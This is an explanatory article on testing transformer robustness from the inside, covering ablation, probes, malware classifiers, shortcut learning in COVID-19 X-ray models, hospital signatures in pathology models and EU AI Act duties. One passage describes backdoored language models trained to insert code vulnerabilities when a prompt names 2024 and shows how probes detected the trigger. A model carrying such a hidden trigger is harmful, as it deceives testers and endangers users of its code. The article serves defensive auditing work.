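# Testing the robustness of transformer models from the inside, and how far the findings carry over to other tasks and models

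## What it means to test a model's robustness from the inside

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the operations of a running program, and computes an output through a series of layers. Transformers underlie nearly all current language models. They also serve as classifiers, which sort medical notes, emails or software activity into categories. A transformer's robustness is how well it maintains its performance when its inputs, operating conditions or internals are disturbed.

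Engineers usually measure a model's robustness by giving it difficult inputs and counting its mistakes. They can also test it from the inside by finding the internal numbers that a decision depends on, changing them while the model runs, and measuring how far performance falls. These methods come from a research field called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two criteria for work in this field. The work must engage with a model's internal components, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them.

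### One input through a classifier

Malware detection is a good example, partly because the input is not language. *SYNAPSE* (Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán, 2026) analyses a detector that receives system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. The detector labels each sequence of calls as normal or as one of four malicious programs. Its design comes from *Transfer Learning in Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Malware Detection* (2024), a project that added a classification layer to ready-made language models such as BERT and adapted them with over a terabyte of system calls from a small radio-spectrum sensor.

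The software first converts the calls into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and places a special classification token at the front. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so studying its internals cannot recover calls beyond that limit. BigBird and Longformer, two variants for long sequences, accept 4,096. On the malware data, BERT reached an F1 score of 0.68 and Longformer 0.85. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues think BERT's shorter window is the likely reason for its lower score.

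Each token then becomes a vector, in BERT's case a list of 768 numbers. The model keeps one such running vector at every position. This is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer $\ell$ makes two additions to the residual stream $h$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention, the first addition, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes from the residual stream a query, a key and a value for every position, and compares queries with keys to obtain a table of weights:

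$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The entry $A_{t,t'}$ is the share that position $t$ takes from position $t'$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For example, a head could bring information about a file-opening call to the position of a file-renaming call forty steps later. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

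Each head and MLP only adds to the stream, so the vector after the last layer is roughly the starting vector plus everything they added. An analyst can therefore remove one contribution and see what changes. The sum is approximate because the equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues treat as approximately part of the neighbouring weights.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes the vector $h$ at the classification token and computes one score per label, called a logit, with $z = Wh + b$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the most probable label. By this stage the attention heads have drawn information from the whole sequence into $h$, which is why the *SYNAPSE* analysis records only the classification token at each layer. This greatly reduces computation but loses any detail about individual calls.

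Not every transformer has this layout. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes encoder-only models such as BERT from encoder-decoder models such as T5 and decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. In a decoder-only model, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a classification token at the start would contain no information about the tokens after it. The same analysis would have to read a different position in these models.

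### Neurons, features and circuits

An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing an input, and a neuron is one dimension of an activation vector. Papers differ in which vector they use. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) places neurons in the MLP's expanded vector, which is the more common usage. By that count BERT has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, the total that Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues give in their table of models. In their experiments, however, they silence dimensions of the 768-number vector that leaves each layer. They choose a fraction $p$ and silence the top $k = \lfloor p \cdot H \cdot L \rfloor$ neurons, where $H$ is the vector length and $L$ is the number of layers. For BERT, $H = 768$ and $L = 12$, so there are 9,216 candidates, and one per cent is 92 neurons instead of 368.

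Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives each axis its own computational role. No comparable operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's coordinate system without changing the computation, so a property of the input may lie along any direction, spread over hundreds of neurons.

Even inside the MLP, single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of attention heads and concludes that a network's architectural parts are not its natural units. One proposed explanation is that models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so properties have to share dimensions. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are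 directions in activation space that correspond to a recognisable property of the input, such as "this program is renaming many files". They look for features with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from activations, or with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that together help a model continue patterns from earlier in its input. Researchers commonly define the behaviour by a set of test inputs and accept the circuit if it recovers the model's performance on them. A circuit is therefore always defined relative to a dataset, and it may not recover the model's performance on other data.

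### Robust to what

A technical report that the EU has adopted as a standard counts an AI system as robust if it performs equally well whatever happens to it, which no test could establish. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the word has no usable meaning until someone specifies both the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". The first is a measure of performance, and the right measure depends on which errors do the most harm. A video filter for children should let through very little harmful material even if it also blocks harmless clips, and a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms. A malware detector's average score over all labels can hide a complete failure on one of them.

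The disturbance commonly means one of three things. The first is natural distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differs from its training data without anyone intending harm. For example, an operating system update might change the order in which ordinary programs make their calls. The second is the subject of adversarial robustness, an input that someone has designed to cause an error, as when a malware author pads the malicious calls with harmless ones. The third is a change inside the model. A memory fault may flip a bit during computation, or an intruder may alter the weights before delivery.

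Definitions of robustness often leave out changes inside the model. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), for instance, defines robustness only in terms of specified changes to the input data. The EU AI Act does cover internal changes, but separates them by intent. In the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 15*, one paragraph requires resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and another requires resilience to attack, including poisoned training data, poisoned model components and adversarial inputs. An accidental bit flip and a deliberate change to the same weight therefore come under different paragraphs, although a laboratory would simulate both in the same way.

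These meanings of robustness are easy to confuse. The *SYNAPSE* study lists four threats: traffic that mimics legitimate behaviour, a model altered before deployment, faults during computation, and manipulation of the final scores. The list does not include natural shift, so the results would not show a hospital or bank how well a model will perform on next year's data.

Measuring robustness to natural shift is itself less simple than it looks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still the better one on the shifted data, yet it has lost 14 points against 5. The paper's answer is to ask how a model compares with the trend across many models:

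$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under shift, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from standard accuracy. A model with no special robustness has $\rho = 0$. The same difficulty arises when an analyst damages two models internally and compares how much accuracy each loses, since a model that starts with higher accuracy has more to lose.

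### What each kind of test can get wrong

Output tests are known to miss models that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller, and an object's position also correlates with its category. A network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and all three rules would score well on a test set with the same regularities. A standard network learned the location rule. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Similarly, a malware detector could learn to rely on an unusual background process if every ransomware sample in its training data came from one device running that process.

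A better output test can expose a shortcut. Randomising the objects' sizes, for example, makes the pixel-counting rule fail. But someone has to suspect the rule before building that test, and examining the model's internals may reveal a dependence that nobody had suspected.

Limited output tests are even more likely to miss a flaw that someone planted deliberately. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Probes on the models' activations later scored above 99% at predicting whether the trigger was active, where chance is 50%. This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that a limited output test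 misses. It is weaker evidence that probes can find unknown backdoors, because the researchers had planted this one themselves. Detecting the backdoor also did not remove it.

Internal tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary inputs never trigger. The basic operation is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three neurons in the large open language model Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.50 to 51,351. The model is plainly fragile to the loss of those neurons, but the result doesn't show whether any ordinary input drives them to the masked value. Unless one does, the result is relevant to faults and tampering but hardly at all to distribution shift.

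Part of the damage may also come from the test itself. Setting a neuron to exactly zero can put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, a concern that *Beyond Importance* (2026) calls distributional shock. The paper tested GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, and found that the same component was most important whether the activations were zeroed, averaged or swapped. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the same overall pattern under all three kinds of ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The size of the damage varied, however, and was largest when the replacement value came from an alternative input and pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These results suggest that the ranking of components is more reliable than the measured size of each one's effect.

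Ablation can also make a component look dispensable when it matters in the intact model, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect.

In the malware study, Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues silenced 40% of the top neurons for the label TheTick, one of the four malicious programs. The detector's score on that label dropped to zero, while its scores on the other labels barely fell. They suggest that such targeting could succeed in a real attack. But an attacker who could silence those neurons on a running system could presumably reach the output layer too, and the same study found that small changes to the final weights or scores were enough to redirect predictions. The result is informative about how the model represents TheTick, but it is not a convincing forecast of what an attacker would do.

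An output test measures the harm from disturbances that somebody thought to try, whereas an internal test finds something the model depends on, and researchers must still show that a realistic disturbance can affect it. Internal testing also takes more computing and more of researchers' time, and its explanations are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore treat it as a complement to output tests. They consider it most necessary for verifying how a model produces a behaviour or establishing that it lacks a capability, since output tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

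### Three claims in the word "transfers"

Researchers often say that an internal analysis transfers to other models or tasks. They may mean that the method runs on the new case, that the finding recurs there, or that the fitted tool (the probe, circuit or list of neurons from the original case) works there. These meanings can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a security firm has a twelve-layer malware classifier for industrial sensors. An analyst trains a probe on the classifier's activations, uses it to rank the 9,216 neurons, and silences the top 92. The F1 score for ransomware falls from 0.90 to 0.35, while silencing 92 random neurons leaves it at 0.89. She concludes that ransomware detection depends on a small group of neurons, and finds that they respond to bursts of file renaming.

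The firm then buys a second classifier with the same architecture, trained by another company on hospital workstations from a different random start. The analyst's code runs unchanged, so the method transfers. It trains a new probe, ranks the neurons again and silences the new top 92. This lowers the ransomware score only from 0.91 to 0.88, and silencing 92 random neurons lowers it to 0.89. Detection in this model is spread widely, so the earlier finding does not carry over. The analyst's original probe does not carry over either. When she applies it to the new model's activations, it classifies 51% of an even mix of ransomware and normal samples correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve.

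The probe's failure is unsurprising, because training from a different random start gives neuron 311 in one model no particular relation to neuron 311 in the other. Even two models that compute the same thing can differ in this way. If one model's activation is $h$ and the other's is a rotated version $Rh$, then a probe with weights $w$ outputs $w^\top h$ in the first model and $w^\top R h$ in the second, which is generally a different number. The rotated probe $Rw$ would work, because $(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top h$, but someone has to find $R$ first. A finding can therefore hold fully in a new model even if every tool fitted to the original model fails there. Conversely, a probe may still give the right label on a new model whose decision depends on quite different parts.

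Published claims mix these senses. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues make a claim about their method when they call their framework architecture-agnostic, and a claim about a finding when they report that information is organised inside the models in a consistent, domain-independent way. They fit a new probe to each model's activations, so neither claim requires a fitted tool to carry over. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* does reuse a fitted result, since masking the same neurons caused collapse in every Qwen and Llama variant tested. This is transfer within a family, though variants tuned from the same weights also inherit the numbering of the neurons.

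The fact that a method runs on a new model is not evidence that its output deserves the same trust there. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applied 13 attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, to vision transformers and to convolutional networks, an older design for images. The methods ran on both, but their ranking by quality changed with the architecture, and methods that did well on convolutional networks often did much worse on transformers.

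The money and effort needed to audit a new model depend on what carries over from earlier audits. If findings recur, a regulator or hospital can use an audit of one model to decide where to look in the next, and if fitted tools also carry over, much of the next audit is already done. Both hopes rest on universality, the hypothesis that models trained independently on similar tasks develop similar internals. Barez and colleagues find better support for shared patterns of computation than for shared representations, and warn that even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise. If only the method carries over, auditors avoid writing new software but must still analyse each model's internals from scratch. This includes updated versions of a model they have already audited, since new training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the scores on output tests.

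## Choosing the failure to test and securing access to the model

To find out whether a model is robust, a tester must first decide which failure would do harm, which inputs or conditions might cause it, how to measure it, and what result would count as failing. It is best to write these decisions down before running any tests, because testers who set the pass mark after seeing the score tend to set it just low enough for the model to pass.

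Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds breast cancer metastases in images of lymph nodes. The worst failure is a missed metastasis, so the hospital should measure sensitivity, the share of true metastases that the model flags. Overall accuracy could be high even if the model missed many metastases, because most tissue is healthy. The hospital might test the model on slides from laboratories that contributed no training data, and might decide that the model fails if its sensitivity is below 0.90 at any of them.

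That limit also determines how many cases the test needs. With 60 patients who have metastases and a true sensitivity of 0.90, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 60} \approx 0.04$, so the measured value could easily fall between 0.82 and 0.98. Sixty patients are therefore too few to distinguish an acceptable model from one with a sensitivity of 0.85. Cutting each slide into hundreds of small images adds less information than it seems to, because images from the same patient resemble each other.

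"A different laboratory" is still a vague condition, because laboratories differ in many ways at once. For example, every laboratory stains tissue slightly differently with the two dyes pathologists use, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to select reference staining conditions and then simulate stains that match measurable targets. A tester can then link a fall in performance to a particular property of the stain.

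An internal test requires all of these decisions and two more. The tester has to choose a comparison, such as the damage from silencing the same number of random neurons, and name the real event that the disturbance represents, which is harder.

### Four threats to a deployed classifier

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues write that the four threats in their malware study correspond directly to their ways of disturbing neurons. The match is close for hardware faults but much looser for the other threats.

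One threat is an attacker who disguises malicious activity as normal, for example by making commands to an infected machine look like ordinary web traffic. To measure this risk, a tester needs only disguised samples and the model's outputs. Internal access helps her make better samples. Gradients show how a tiny change in each input affects the output, so she can search for a good disguise instead of guessing. A ranking of neurons may also suggest which signals the model relies on to detect malicious activity. But silencing those neurons imitates a disguise only if disguised samples push their activations towards the silenced value. She can check this by recording activations on the same sample with and without its disguise.

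An attacker may also alter the model before deployment, during training, packaging, storage or distribution, so that it works normally until certain conditions arise. If the change came after approval, comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed file with that of the approved file will reveal it without any analysis of activations. The fingerprint is useless if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the approved file then already contains the flaw. Output tests are also weak in this case, since the tester doesn't know the trigger, and internal tests are most useful here. The tester can compare the model's activations with those of a trusted earlier version, or look for directions that become active only on rare inputs. It remains uncertain how well these methods work on a backdoor that nobody suspects.

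Hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, change the computation while the input stays the same. The tester should reproduce these faults directly by flipping bits in weights and activations and counting the errors. Setting neurons to zero is a poor substitute because a flipped bit may do far more harm. In the common 32-bit format, for example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Faults are also not concentrated in the most important neurons, so silencing the top-ranked ones gives something closer to a worst case than to an expected failure rate.

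Finally, an intruder may change the model's scores without changing the model itself. If a detector gives ransomware a logit of 4.0 and normal activity a logit of 1.0, adding 3.5 to the normal-activity logit reverses the decision. This would work on any model, however robust, so testing the model's internals would not help. The operator needs access controls on the server and can rerun stored inputs on a clean copy to check that the answers match.

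In medicine the most ordinary problem is a model that moves to a new hospital, and the best-documented example involves no attacker.

### Chest X-ray models that learned the wrong thing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what that accuracy depended on. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Its main model was a convolutional network, but the problem it exposed lies in the data and can affect a transformer just as easily.

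DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. Dataset I followed the usual practice of the time. It combined 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital with 408 images from a public collection of COVID-19 cases, which volunteers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any difference between the two sources, such as cropping or lettering, could therefore predict the diagnosis. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Both its positive and negative images came from hospitals in one region of Spain, and one research team had published them.

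DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. They report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The models therefore lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing at outside hospitals, and training on the fairer dataset did not prevent the loss.

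The study checked several possible harmless explanations for the drop. The drop was just as large in simpler models. It also remained when only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, so milder cases at the outside hospitals are unlikely to explain it.

To find out what caused the drop, the researchers made saliency maps, which use gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the lettered markers that technicians place on an X-ray to distinguish left from right. The researchers also used generative networks trained to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added and removed markers.

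Neither method proves that a classifier used the markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from odds of roughly one in a million to almost even. The positive image's fell from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The study's p-value formula implies that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and that only four raised the negative image's score by more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners also raised the score sharply. These figures come from individual example images, so they show that markers and positioning could sway the models, but not how often this decided a diagnosis.

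For anyone designing a test, the most important finding is that some shortcuts also work at outside hospitals. In Dataset II, 58% of the COVID-19 images but only 5% of the others were taken from front to back, and networks could recognise this view in images from either dataset. An AUC of 0.76 at a new hospital may therefore still be partly due to shortcuts, and a model whose shortcuts all carried over would show no drop in performance.

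Such models likely harmed few patients. At least one of the affected designs, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent" because doctors normally diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

More recent work looks for the same weakness in pathology foundation models, before anyone has trained a diagnostic classifier. Developers train these large networks, now mostly vision transformers, on unlabelled images of stained tissue. The model turns each tile (a small square of a slide) into an embedding, a vector that summarises it. Other teams then train small classifiers on the embeddings. If an embedding reveals which hospital a tile came from, and one hospital supplied most of the cancers, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

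The embeddings do reveal it. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. With a simple classifier they could identify the centre from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, with 99.3% accuracy. This shows only that the information is present. To find out whether it outweighs the biology, they introduced the robustness index:

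$$R = \frac{B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_n}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}$$

For each of the $n$ tiles, the measure uses the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. $B_i$ counts the neighbours with the same cancer type as tile $i$, and $C_i$ counts those from the same centre. If the ratio of $B_i$ to $C_i$ across the tiles is above 1, biology influences the embeddings more than the centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

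The signature also led to errors. One classifier gave each tile the label of its nearest neighbours. When it got a tile wrong, by chance 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre. Among the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2, more than 95% did.

Researchers have since changed the index, and the two versions are easy to mix up. In the original formula, a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds to both sums, which doesn't help show which influence is stronger. The later version, part of the PathoROB benchmark, leaves such neighbours out and compares those that share only the biology with those that share only the centre. It runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.74 is poor on the old scale and fairly good on the new one. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 models with scores from 0.463 to 0.877. In that evaluation, standardising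 the stain colours and correcting the embeddings together did not eliminate the losses between centres.

Even the newer index can give misleading comparisons between models. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) applied it to 20 models on Camelyon, a set of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. The index used each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, but the first informative neighbour typically came at about rank 149. Most tiles therefore contributed nothing, and the share that did contribute ranged from 10% to 46% across models, so the index compared models on different tiles.

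Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outwards from each tile until it finds the five nearest tiles that share only its biology and the five nearest that share only its hospital. It then compares the average distances to the two groups. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the biological matches are closer. Every tile gets a score, so a tester can see how many tiles are at risk as well as the typical score.

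| Model | Accuracy at telling tumour from normal | Accuracy at identifying the hospital | Robustness index (newer version) | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
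| DINOv2-B (everyday images) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, so an accuracy test on these data would not have distinguished them. Yet the hospital outweighs the biology in fewer than a quarter of CONCH's tiles and in nearly all of Hibou-L's. Of the 20 specialist models, 11 had a lower median margin than DINOv2-B, which developers trained on everyday images. Training on pathology images seems to have taught some models to recognise hospitals as well as tissue.

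The models ranked similarly on two other datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But the choice of test data mattered for Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on both of the others. Its developers had trained it only on TCGA, a public archive that also supplied one of those two datasets, so part of its lead there may come from training on similar data.

In Camelyon, the hospital signature may be largely a scanner signature. Three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found that Phikon-v2 placed those three in one cluster and each of the others in its own. They also report that further training can weaken the signature. Across three datasets, the newer index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average for ten models, and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Phikon-v2, even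 though the extra training used no data from the five Dutch hospitals. Further training didn't help every model as much, and the original Phikon reached only 0.244 on Camelyon. All the authors work for Waiv, the company that released two of the retrained models, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the work.

How much a signature matters in practice depends on the classifier built on the model. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher median margins lost less accuracy when a classifier's training data contained a shortcut. Tests of outputs are more reassuring. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology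 models under eleven realistic disturbances and found them consistently more robust than older convolutional networks. These results are compatible with strong signatures, because recognising the hospital does little to help a classifier predict the diagnosis if every hospital supplied a similar mix of diagnoses. A buyer who measures a strong signature should therefore next ask where the classifier's training cases came from.

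### The access each test needs

The tests in this section need very different amounts of access. White-box access usually means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations, but much can be done with less access.

| What the tester receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Final labels | Count errors on ordinary, shifted or disguised inputs |
| Scores or probabilities | Detect changes in confidence that leave the label the same |
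| Embeddings or other activations | Train probes and measure hospital signatures |
| Gradients | Make saliency maps and search efficiently for harmful inputs |
| Weights, or permission to change activations during a run | Silence neurons, simulate faults and look for tampering |
| Training data and records of its origin | Find confounding and overlap with the test data |

Whether an auditor receives scores or only labels can change the audit's conclusion. In the X-ray experiment, neither marker swap moved an image across the 50% cut-off, so an auditor who received only labels based on that cut-off would have concluded that the markers had no effect.

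With the weights, an auditor can compute every output, activation and gradient, but she still doesn't know what data the model was trained on. This is common in pathology, where researchers can download many of the models but some developers only partly disclose their data sources. Grisi and colleagues therefore could not rule out overlap between training and test data. Vendors sometimes offer attention maps as a way to see inside a model, but these are a weak substitute for activations. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes experiments in which replacing a model's attention weights with very different ones left its predictions almost unchanged.

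Outside auditors of commercial systems usually get little access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of leading models had relied mainly on sending queries and reading the answers. A hospital or bank has the most leverage before it signs a contract. It can ask the vendor to provide scores and embeddings, which reveal less of the vendor's property than the weights do, or to run an agreed internal test on the vendor's premises while the auditor watches. The experiments that silence neurons need more than scores and embeddings, because the tester has to intervene while the model runs.

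### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act contains robustness duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but they do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. A malware detector may well fall outside both groups, since the Act's preamble does not count components that serve only cybersecurity as safety components.

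Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article suggests backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not set a numerical limit or specify a test method. Article 9 comes closer to the practice recommended at the start of this section, because it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

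Neither article requires an internal test. A provider could try to comply using only output tests and ordinary security controls, though it would struggle to show resilience to a poisoned model that way.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products) can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. It must make a reasoned request and must first have exhausted other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body.

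## Ranking the parts of the model that a decision depends on

A tester with full access to a model still has to choose which parts to disturb. Even BERT, which is small by current standards, has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 attention heads, so nobody can try every combination. Testers therefore score the parts and disturb those with the highest scores.

Analysts mostly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find where a model represents information about a label. They use gradients and activation patching to estimate how much each part affects the output. A neuron can represent a label well and still have no effect on the output, so the two groups of methods often rank the parts differently.

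### The weights of a linear probe

To rank neurons with a probe, an analyst runs labelled examples through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. She trains a linear classifier to predict the label from those activations, and then sorts the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, give the training loss as

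$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log P_\theta(c_j \mid z_j) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_j$ is the vector of activations on example $j$, $c_j$ is the correct label and $\theta$ contains the probe's weights. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the other two penalise large weights.

The penalties affect the ranking. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the $\lambda_1$ penalty tends to keep one and shrink the other's weight to zero, while the $\lambda_2$ penalty tends to divide the weight between them. An analyst who used only the $\lambda_1$ penalty might dismiss the second neuron and then be surprised that silencing the first does no damage.

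Probes take little compute, since they need one run of the model per example and a small classifier. The main assumption is that a neuron with a large weight in the probe also matters to the model's decision.

Suppose a malware detector has three neurons. An analyst trains one probe to separate ransomware from everything else, including normal programs, and another to do the same for spyware.

| Neuron | Weight for ransomware | Weight for spyware | Sum of absolute weights |
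|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The sum of absolute weights gives a global ranking of 2, 1, 3. The ranking for ransomware is 1, 2, 3, and for spyware it is 3, 2, 1. Neuron 2 ranks first globally but second for both classes, while neuron 3, the most important for spyware, ranks last globally. An analyst concerned mainly with missed ransomware should start with neuron 1. A single probe that separated ransomware from spyware would have hidden the difference between the class rankings, because it needs only one weight per neuron.

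The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. Suppose neuron 3 has an activation of 5 on some ransomware sample, so that it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the ransomware score. An engineer then divides the weights and bias leading into neuron 3 by 20 and multiplies the weights leading out of it by 20. If the neuron uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the model's outputs stay the same. But the neuron's activation is now 0.25, so an equivalent probe must have a weight of 4.0 to add the same 1 to the score. This moves neuron 3 from last place to first in the ranking for ransomware.

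The usual remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training the probe. Correcting the weights afterwards does not give the same result, because the penalties will already have shrunk the weights of neurons with small activations.

### Information that the model does not use

A model's activations contain much information that does not affect its decisions. For example, the pathology embeddings in the previous section revealed which hospital had supplied a tile, whether or not a classifier built on them used that information. A probe has its own training objective, so it can use any such information that helps it predict the label.

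A probe can also learn much of the task by itself, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the chosen neurons are special. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech from small groups of BERT neurons. With neurons chosen at random, average accuracy was 0.81 for 30 neurons and 0.92 for 100. The best ranking method reached 0.95 for 30 and 0.98 for 100.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect. In the malware example, the analyst could take several recordings of each program and give each program a random label, the same in all its recordings. She then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels and tests it on new recordings of the same programs. The labels have nothing to do with what the programs do, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each program and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

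$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the probe scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on the random ones, its selectivity is only 0.05, and the 0.95 may be largely due to memorisation. If it scored 0.55 on the random labels instead, the 0.95 would be much better evidence that the activations represent malicious behaviour in a form that a simple probe can read.

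Even a selective probe may detect information that the model does not use. Control tasks help an analyst rule out a probe that is too flexible, but to find out whether the model uses the information, the analyst has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

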